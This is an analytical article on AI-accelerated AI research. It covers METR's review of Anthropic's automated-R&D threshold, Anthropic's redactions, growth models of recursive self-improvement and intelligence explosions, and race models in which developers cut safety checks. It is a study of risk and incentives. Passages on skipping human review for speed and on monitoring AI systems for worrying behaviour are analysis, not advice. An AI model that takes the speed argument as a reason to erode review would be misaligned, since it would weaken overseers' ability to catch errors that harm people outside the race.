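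If Anthropic released every model after the same delay between training and release, the public trend would have the same shape as the private one but run a few months behind. The public indices should then steepen once models of this generation come out. If Anthropic now holds its best models back for longer than it used to, released models will continue to understate its pace. Epoch AI's index also tracks the best model from any company, so Anthropic could speed up considerably without changing that index much.

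The three unreleased models strongly affect the trend because they are the last points in only a year of data. Several forecasters moved their dates forward after METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz wrote that they should have done so months earlier, and asked whether they were really "this sensitive to the exact set of points on the AECI graph".

Anthropic's and METR's estimates over the second half of 2026 look like this:

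| Period | Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| July | Anthropic's public risk report of August | less than 2x |
| July | METR's calculation from the private version of that report | 1.97x |
| September | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5x |
| By early November | Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7x |
| October | METR, from AECI scores | 1.9x (1.5 to 2.8) |
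| October | METR's overall judgment | about 2x (1.3 to 3) |

The estimates rest on different models and different evidence, so the drop from 1.97 in July to 1.9 in October doesn't mean that Anthropic slowed down. The estimates also conflict less than they seem to. In September Anthropic had not yet declared a sustained doubling, but "at least 1.5x" is consistent with one, and 1.7 lies well inside METR's interval. Anthropic and METR disagreed much more about whether the company had crossed a threshold it had set for itself.

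### Anthropic's warning threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published plan for handling the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for automated R&D. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, an article in the newsletter Future Shock, that there are two ways to meet it. One is for Anthropic to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not seem close to this.

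Anthropic can also meet the threshold by doubling its pace of progress, compared with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must be likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Doubling every researcher's productivity wouldn't be enough unless the models also improved twice as fast.

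In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D. That spring, METR agreed with the conclusion but said the report didn't adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

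METR's broader objection was that Anthropic had overlooked how far AI could speed up research before automating all of it. METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own evaluations had since shown that Opus 4.6 couldn't do this kind of R&D, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field. Outsiders would have had trouble repeating the assessment. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's case relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

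By August 2026, the main question was how much AI was speeding up research. Anthropic said in its second risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). It still rated the risk from automated R&D as low. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found the company noticeably less confident in that rating, because models now scored near the top of its best task-based tests. When every new model scores that high, the tests can no longer show whether the next one is more capable.

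METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also accepted that the risk was low, but found it "plausible" that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR had seen a private version of the risk report and thought the public version understated the acceleration. It calculated that Anthropic's figures in the private version implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at both METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by that date.

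The data are too noisy to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Whether the threshold has been crossed also depends on what caused the speedup and whether it will continue, and both are matters of judgment. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the investigation, compared METR's October findings with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

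Anthropic strengthened its warnings to investors within a week, in documents it filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. On 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it might soon meet the threshold. *Anthropic підійшов дуже близько до створення самозбудованого ШІ* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the company also warned that its models could advance faster than its ability to develop, test and deploy safeguards for them. That warning describes the shrinking safety margin, though companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such filings.

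According to Zinner, Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on either an observed or an expected doubling.

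Acting on expectations makes sense for a warning system. By the time a new model's scores show a faster trend, the company has already done the research behind it and has probably started using the model for more research. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because the company hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to plans for closer monitoring and better security. Zinner describes a plan to record critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. Anthropic also plans to assess its models' alignment systematically and to run internal tests of its safeguards that find more weaknesses than outside participants in its bug-bounty programmes do.

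Anthropic's policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In other words, its caution depends partly on what its rivals do. This doesn't show that faster research has increased that dependence, because a company could have written the same sentence before its models did any research.

### What Anthropic withheld

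Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact anything in the report that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the conclusions depended on it. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that might help other AI developers go faster.

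The missing material includes most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate, the analysis of bottlenecks and the forecasts for future models. Readers can examine METR's argument from the AECI scores, but they can't check what convinced METR that AI had caused most of the acceleration, or judge whether the missing evidence is stronger or weaker than what remains. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it is stronger. METR says that much of it has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to fit it together. METR concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than would be ideal.

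Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would add to the risks that worry METR. He also called the information commercially sensitive. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

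The safety argument for the redactions is reasonable, but it is hard to separate from the commercial one, because a company that wanted only to protect its lead would remove much the same passages. Someone who could read the full report and had no stake in Anthropic's success could judge whether each redaction was necessary. METR comes close to being such a reader, but it can't publish what it saw. Mowshowitz backs a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers see the material without giving it to competitors.

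McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish an analysis of its speed within weeks, including where it stood against its scaling policy. On 9 November, in the Mythos 5.2 system card, the company again said it planned to publish more soon. When Zinner looked three days later, the newest dated entry on its policy page was still the August risk report, and he found no announcement there or in its newsroom that it had met the threshold. An investor reading the share documents could learn that the company had met the threshold before someone who followed its safety pages.

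METR assessed only Anthropic. This matters for the race because a developer that pauses falls behind by however much its rivals progress in the meantime. If Anthropic has doubled its pace, OpenAI and Google would now fall further behind by waiting. Whether the same is true for Anthropic depends on how fast those two are moving, and Google has reported no significant speedup. The redactions may keep rivals from copying Anthropic's methods, but rivals can still learn from the published conclusion that Anthropic has probably doubled its speed. They therefore have a reason to hurry, though they have little means of checking whether they need to.

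## Growth models of AI that speeds up AI research

If METR is right, Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, mostly because of AI. From here, the pace could keep climbing as better models do more of the research, or fall back as the easy improvements run out. Researchers use growth models to work out which assumptions lead to each result.

### The simplest model

Let A be the quality of AI software, meaning how much a developer gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let E be research effort. Much of the recent work starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technology in general:

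growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort multiplies growth by only 2^0.6, or about 1.5, because people working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once A doubles, the same effort yields 2^(−0.5), or about 71%, of the earlier growth rate.

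While people do all the research, progress slows down unless the company keeps hiring. Once AI does the research, A feeds back into E. A developer whose software becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E rises in proportion to A and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. The table shows both cases for β = 0.5, assuming the first doubling takes a year.

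| Doubling of A | Months it takes if λ = 0.6 | Months it takes if λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2nd | 11.2 | 12.9 |
| 3rd | 10.4 | 13.8 |
| 4th | 9.7 | 14.8 |
| 5th | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| 10th | 6.4 | 22.4 |
| All ten together | 90 | 167 |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. They take seven and a half years if λ is 0.6, ten years if λ equals β, and almost fourteen years if λ is 0.4. A developer can therefore cross the threshold without an explosion. With λ at 0.6, software that has improved a thousandfold is doubling only twice as fast as it did at the start.

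A bigger gap between λ and β makes progress accelerate much more. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Alan Chan, Christoph Winter and colleagues, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, use 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, the averages of estimates for three areas of AI research. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months. The calculation assumes that AI does all the research, and it ignores shortages of compute and data.

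A λ above 1 is odd, because it means doubling the effort more than doubles the pace, and some other models rule this out. But it doesn't matter very much here, because with λ at 1 and β scaled down in proportion, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

It's less clear that λ is larger than β. The central estimates put λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9, but for two of the three areas the 90% interval includes values below 1. The estimates also come from a period when developers were adding compute very quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also note that most estimates leave out improvements in post-training. Including them would raise λ/β.

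### The work that AI doesn't speed up

AI doesn't yet do all of the research, and under Amdahl's law the part it doesn't do limits the overall speed-up. In the earlier example, AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, so the whole project runs about 3.6 times as fast. A project that used to need 80 days of coding and experiments and 20 days of human judgment and review would now take 8 + 20 = 28 days, and the human share of the schedule would rise from 20% to 71%.

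Making the AI another ten times faster would cut the project to 20.8 days, while halving the human part would cut it to 18. Before automation, halving the human part would have shortened the project by only 10%, but now it would shorten it by 36%. The saving is ten days in both cases, but those days are now a much larger share of the project. The company therefore has more reason to shorten review, even if it values review as much as before. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect a similar effect across the economy. Cognitive tasks that still need people would become bottlenecks, which would raise the pressure to automate them.

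A company can shorten the human part by hiring more reviewers, having AI do the reviewing, or checking less. Amdahl's law doesn't distinguish between these options because it includes only time, not mistakes. Checking less can easily slow the project down. Suppose halving review saves ten days but adds a 40% chance of a bug that takes 30 days to fix. The expected delay is 12 days, more than the ten saved, so even a company that cares only about speed should keep the review. The incentive to keep it is weaker for mistakes that hurt other people or come to light only after release, because those mistakes don't delay the project.

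Amdahl's law may also overstate how much the human part of the work limits the speedup. It assumes that doing more of one kind of work can't make up for doing less of another. In practice, a team that is short of good judgment can partly compensate by running more experiments, as Anthropic's agents did when they tried hundreds of ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) includes this kind of substitution in a growth model. If AI can do 80% of the tasks, the paper's formula and its value for how well tasks substitute for each other give a maximum research output of about 62 times what people could produce alone, compared with 5 times under Amdahl's law. Reaching that maximum would take practically unlimited AI labour.

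Tadepalli also separates two kinds of progress that the simplest model treats as one. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it gets done per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, while if only capability improves, the same chips have to be spread across more tasks. He separates the two because a model with a single quantity of "research effort" implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

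For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, the returns to both capability and efficiency must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of his simulations. The figure is near 50% mainly because nobody knows how fast efficiency is improving. Progress keeps accelerating in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves slowest, and in 85% of the fifth where it improves fastest.

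### Four ways to extend the model

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, models AI research together with the rest of the economy. In the model, research in one sector makes other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research combined with 5% automation elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years, meaning that the growth curve becomes vertical.

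*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces an improvement around a loop in which better software makes models more capable, more capable models do more research, and that research improves the software. It multiplies the strengths of these links and adds the effect of existing software on further discoveries. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a "reproduction number", much like the one epidemiologists use for infections. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines how long each trip around the loop takes.

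| Paper | When progress feeds itself | Role of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Technological and economic feedback together outweigh diminishing returns | Can grow, because higher output pays for more research |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Software that is 1% better makes new improvements come more than 1% faster | Fixed in the basic model; income from AI buys more of it in a later version |
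| Burtsev | Each gain comes back as a larger gain one development cycle later | More of it speeds up progress but leaves the threshold where it was |
| Ord | The growth rate keeps rising with capability; a vertical curve also needs the time per generation to shrink towards zero | Fixed |

Burtsev's reproduction number equals the boost that better AI could give to research, times the fraction of that boost that survives the development process, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Gains compound if the number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. Suppose the potential boost is twice the rate at which research gets harder. If 60% of the boost survives, the number is 1.2. If slow human review or a shortage of chips lets only 40% through, it is 0.8. In this model, the checks that protect a developer could also keep its gains from compounding. But cutting those checks wouldn't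 necessarily make gains compound, because bad work that fails later in the process doesn't count as a surviving gain.

The loop can also run through several companies, because developers read each other's papers, use the same software and hire each other's staff. Suppose that each of two similar companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own improvements and gets another 0.4 from the other's. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together each reaches 1.1, which is enough. If Anthropic's redactions to METR's report stop the company's methods from spreading, they weaken this shared loop, whatever the company's motives were.

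Burtsev and Ord both treat delay as very important. In Burtsev's model, extra effort can't make gains multiply faster than once per development cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.2, a gain can grow by at most 44% in a year if the cycle takes six months, but can roughly double if it takes three. A developer with plenty of effort to spare would therefore want to shorten the cycle, which includes testing a model before using it for research.

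Ord uses delay to question whether singularities are likely. In the earlier example with λ at 0.6, all future doublings together take only about 15 years, so A becomes infinite. This would require doublings that last weeks, then hours, then seconds. If each generation of AI takes at least some fixed time to build, A stays finite at every date, however large the improvements are. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field believes A would become infinite. He points out that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity, for example if A rises at a rate proportional to A × log(A). The usual equation with an exponent on A leaves out these cases because any exponent high enough to give faster-than-exponential growth also produces a singularity.

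It is unclear how short a generation could get. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more, although developers might get around this by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training.

Ord also objects that models like these often measure efficiency rather than intelligence. They describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, but each AI researcher is no cleverer than before. He treats this as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself smarter whenever that was more useful.

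### Compute as a bottleneck

AI research needs compute for experiments, for training the final model and for running the AI systems that do the research. Tadepalli's model covers only the last, so his 49% figure doesn't account for a shortage of compute for experiments or training. The omission could be large, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and about 10% to final training runs.

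Better software reduces the compute needed for experiments, but it does the same for final training runs, so developers can train bigger models on the same chips. If experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to inform, developers can't run more useful experiments than before. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone couldn't cause an explosion under those conditions. Nobody knows whether experiments do have to grow in this way. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at very large scale, but researchers already extrapolate from them with some success and could get better at it.

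Some software improvements might be useless without more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the level of software and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more training compute. Real progress is unlikely to be that rigid, but there is evidence that past software gains were larger at larger compute scales, so their size may depend on continued growth in compute.

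These limits could make acceleration temporary. AI will probably help most with the parts of training that are easiest to check, such as making code run faster, and some of these have little room for improvement. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as fast on that chip. Once AI has made most of the possible gains in such parts, further progress depends on the others. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt", and to the developers experiencing it, it might look a lot like the start of an explosion.

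A company can also buy its way past a shortage, because better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this is obviously already happening at individual companies, though they expect the wider economic loops to work more slowly than the software loop.

### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

In a September 2026 post on the blog Noahpinion, Naam argued that the self-improvement loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve far faster than almost any other technology and eventually to improve itself autonomously, but he doubts that this self-improvement will run away without a major conceptual breakthrough.

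Part of Naam's case rests on OpenAI's records of real research tasks from the first seven months of 2026. On tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models finished without help only 86% of the time. Naam estimates that their success rate fell to 80% on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. Extrapolating from benchmark scores would have suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol could reach that rate on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long. An AI that ran its own research would have to complete many such tasks in sequence over weeks or months. Naam grants that the benchmark tasks differ from OpenAI's, and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

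This is good evidence that AI can't yet do research alone, but weaker evidence of how strong the loop is, because that depends on what people and AI produce together. Anthropic's staff told METR that their speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people. OpenAI has reported newer results, in which agents completed nearly half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. These results don't refute Naam's figure, because a model that succeeds half the time on tasks of that length can still need much shorter tasks to succeed 80% of the time.

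Cunningham and colleagues test this more directly. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, and estimate how strongly scores on Epoch AI's capability index respond to better software. With these numbers, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, AI's effect on engineers' productivity was still hard to distinguish from zero. If AI had since made researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff guessed in its poll, each point would multiply productivity by 4^(1/16), a gain of about 9%. The loop would then need to be about 1.7 times stronger, rather than 5 to 10 times.

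But the fourfold gain is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, each point added about 4%, and the loop was about 3.5 times too weak. On this scale, Naam's range corresponds to a total gain of 1.3 to 1.6 times. That is not unreasonable, though METR's October estimate makes it harder to defend for Anthropic. On a simple reading of METR's figures, AI's extra help made the company's progress about 1.6 times as fast. Since growing compute drives part of that progress, research productivity must have risen by a factor of more than 1.6. METR's estimate is uncertain enough that Naam's range could still be right.

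The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would lower the threshold to about 7%, and a fourfold gain in productivity would be enough to cross it. But research effort may recently have grown much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold, because the same software progress would have taken more effort than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

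Tadepalli's estimates from late October also suggest a stronger loop than Naam's do. If the loop were 5 to 10 times too weak, as Naam estimates, its returns would be 0.1 to 0.2, which is below Tadepalli's 95% intervals for both efficiency and capability. However, Tadepalli estimates whether acceleration would eventually sustain itself as AI takes over more research, whereas Naam is judging the loop as it is now. The loop could therefore be too weak now but become strong enough later. Cunningham and colleagues think it has been getting stronger.

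Naam therefore probably overstates how far the loop is from sustaining itself, at least at Anthropic. His conclusion that it doesn't yet do so has held up better. Cunningham and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and a doubled pace wouldn't contradict it. As Burtsev stresses, a developer can move very fast with a reproduction number below 1, and may look no different just after the number passes 1.

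### Faster development without an explosion

A loop that can't sustain itself can still speed up development for years. Take a company whose software doubles in quality every 12 months, and suppose that AI suddenly multiplies its research effort by 3.6, as in the example with the 28-day project. With λ at 0.4, growth rises by a factor of 3.6^0.4, or about 1.7, and the next doubling takes 7.2 months. With β at 0.5, the loop is too weak to sustain itself, so each later doubling takes 7% longer than the one before, even if AI research effort keeps growing in proportion to A. The company would still take about five and a half years to slow to its old pace.

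At the start of that period, a rival that pauses for a month falls about 1.7 times as far behind as it would have before. Ord worries that a wider gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind makes a winner-takes-all outcome more likely, which would give both of them more reason to hurry. The gap widens whether the leader's loop is just above the threshold or well below it, and a rival would struggle to tell which from outside. The pressure to race therefore doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion happening or on anyone expecting one.

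## Game theory models of the race between developers

When rivals' research speeds up, a developer that pauses falls further behind. Whether it cuts safety work to keep up depends on what the leader wins, how much a small lead helps and how much harm a rushed AI system could do. Researchers were modelling this choice long before AI could do research, and most of their models take the speed of research as given. These models explain why developers take risks, but working out what automation changes takes an extra step.

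### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams never finish, so once a team has won, the chance of disaster depends only on that team's safety level.

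A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but that only costs the team something if it would have won anyway. With n equally placed teams, the chance of that is 1/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

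s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

More teams make the race more dangerous. With five teams, each expects to lose 80% of the time, so it has little reason to worry about how unsafe its own AI would be. Cutting safety still improves its chances of winning as much as it would with fewer teams.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

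| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about capabilities raises the risk because teams can use it to judge when cutting safety will benefit them. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks with safety. If everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.6. To overtake it, the second team would have to drop its safety to 0.3, for an expected payoff of 0.3. It has no reason to do so, because it gets the same payoff by letting the leader win. With a lead of 0.1 and the same enmity, the leader's safety falls to 0.2.

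Adding teams can occasionally reduce the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, the winner among many teams is unlikely to be a weak one that took large risks. With μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

### How much a small lead matters

In that model the best score always wins, so even a tiny lead can be worth a big risk. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race. A competitor's odds of winning are exp(m × gap), where the gap is its lead in performance and m measures how decisive a lead is. With a gap of 0.1, the leader wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 95% if m is 30.

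Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is enough to decide the winner. Letting developers see each other's capabilities adds to the risk only in these races. In other races it makes them safer, because developers that find out they are far apart compete less hard, and those that are close gain little by cutting back on safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues model states building military technology, and some of their examples are about mistaken beliefs. In 1957, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. AI developers that have to guess how much their rivals' research has sped up could make the same error. But openness can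 also start a race. The United States learned from the launch of Sputnik that it was slightly behind, and hurried to launch its own satellite.

The same paper suggests that states expecting rapid progress probably also believe small leads are decisive. If developers think this way, AI that speeds up research would make them more willing to take risks. The suggestion rests largely on the history of the atomic bomb and is not a result of the model.

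### A race with many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers choose in every round whether to play safe or unsafe. A safe developer pays a cost and moves one step. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves s steps, where s stands for speed and is greater than 1. Whoever finishes first takes a large prize. An unsafe developer risks a setback that wipes out its winnings, and the risk grows the more often it plays unsafe.

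Developers also earn money during the race. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), which uses a version of the same race, developers split a fixed benefit in proportion to their speed. In an example from *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe developer earns 1.0 in a round against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer earns 2.4 and 2.0 respectively. Skipping safety therefore earns a developer more in every round, whatever the rival does, and the only deterrent is the risk of a setback.

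Han and colleagues simulate a population of developers that tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. In short races, where the final prize dwarfs the income from each round, two thresholds matter:

- Developers as a group do better by being safe if the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/s. Racing unsafely brings the prize s times sooner, which makes up for the setbacks only if they are rare enough.
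- Safe strategies spread only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s). This bar is higher because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize.

With s = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers end up unsafe even though all of them would be better off safe. Adding developers that start out safe and then copy their rival doesn't change this. In long races, where income along the way matters more than the prize, safe strategies do much better. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) later had people play a version of this race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

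Han and colleagues conclude that when the risk of a setback is below the lower threshold, regulation could do harm by slowing a race that is worth running fast. But they judge this by the developers' average payoff, which doesn't count people outside the race. Going fast at a 30% risk of a setback may make sense if the setback is a failed product, but much less so if it is a catastrophe.

### More developers and more resources

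Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

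When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could help explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while building it.

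In the model, giving every developer more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. Extra resources can leave more room for safety when there are few developers, but they increase risk when the number of developers is above the same critical number. AI that does research resembles an extra resource, so automating research could make a race between two or three developers safer and a race between many developers more dangerous. This inference holds only if AI helps with safety about as much as with speed.

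### What faster research changes

If rivals advance 15 points a year, close to the recent pace on Epoch AI's index, a developer that waits four months falls 5 points behind them. If they advance 1.9 times as fast, the ratio METR found for Anthropic, it falls 9.5 points behind. Both figures are simple calculations and don't show how developers behave. The second also assumes that the rivals have sped up as much as Anthropic, the only developer METR measured.

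The developer is four months behind in both cases. The delay now hurts the developer's chances more only if the race rewards a lead in capability rather than a lead in time. The odds that Emery-Xu and colleagues use depend on the lead in capability. If a 5-point lead gave a developer a 60% chance of beating an otherwise equal rival, a 9.5-point lead would give it a 68% chance.

The answer is different in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), where only arrival dates count. A four-month head start multiplies a developer's odds of winning by about 1.35, however fast everyone is moving. Each assumption is reasonable for some prizes. A company that wants to sign customers before its rivals may care mostly about dates, while a government that fears a rival's cyberweapons will care about how much better those weapons are. Nobody has measured which matters more to frontier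 developers.

Faster research can also change how much speed a developer gains by skipping checks. In the earlier example of a 100-day project, a careless developer that halved the human part was 1.11 times as fast as a careful one. Once AI did the other work ten times faster for both developers, the same shortcut made the careless one 1.56 times as fast as the careful one.

With those speeds, the thresholds in Han and colleagues' short race rise from 10% and 70% to 36% and 79%. The higher upper threshold means that unsafe development wins out at somewhat higher risks than before. The change in the lower threshold may matter more, because developers facing a 20% risk of a setback no longer have a shared interest in agreeing to be careful, even though the danger to everyone else hasn't changed.

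Automation could also turn a long race into a short one. Suppose each round is a fixed stretch of time in which the market pays out 4, and the final prize is worth 10,000. If the race takes 4,000 rounds, the prize is worth 2.5 a round, less than the market pays. At 1.9 times the pace, the race takes about 2,100 rounds and the prize is worth 4.75 a round, more than the market pays, so developers have more reason to care about finishing first.

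In Gan's model, AI speeds up research so that by the end of the period studied, the same compute produces research ten times as fast as at the start. Each company chooses how much of its compute to use for capability research. Three racing companies each use half, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the share at the level best for all three together, they would take 69 months and face a 6% chance.

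These numbers aren't a forecast. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies spend exactly half their compute on research. The comparison between racing and the common rule is more useful, but it also depends on the assumed danger. To accept a month's delay, a racing company needs a safety benefit 33 times as large as the one required under the common rule. That ratio falls to about 7 if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

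Speed also affects how much a delay improves safety. If the risky period takes 9 months instead of 18 but carries the same total risk, one more month of delay reduces the danger only a little over half as much. The company learns about as much about safety in that month, but the models it runs during that time pose more risk per month.

### Can a bigger lead make the leader more careful?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader takes more precautions when its lead is bigger, so faster research might reduce the risk by widening the gaps between developers. For two teams with enmity of 1 that know each other's capabilities, multiplying every capability by 1.9 (raising μ from 1 to 1.9) cuts the chance of disaster from 67% to 43%. However, if skipping precautions also advances a team 1.9 times as far, the two effects cancel out and the risk stays at 67%. Skipping human review could advance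 a team even further than that where review has become the slow part of development.

A bigger lead in index points doesn't necessarily give the leader more time. If all developers move 1.9 times as fast, a four-month lead is 9.5 points instead of 5, but rivals still close it in four months if the leader pauses. The leader gains time only by speeding up more than its rivals. Suppose it starts 5 points ahead and moves at 1.9 times the old pace for a year, while its rival stays at the old pace of 15 points a year. It is then 18.5 points ahead and could stop for almost 15 months before the rival caught up.

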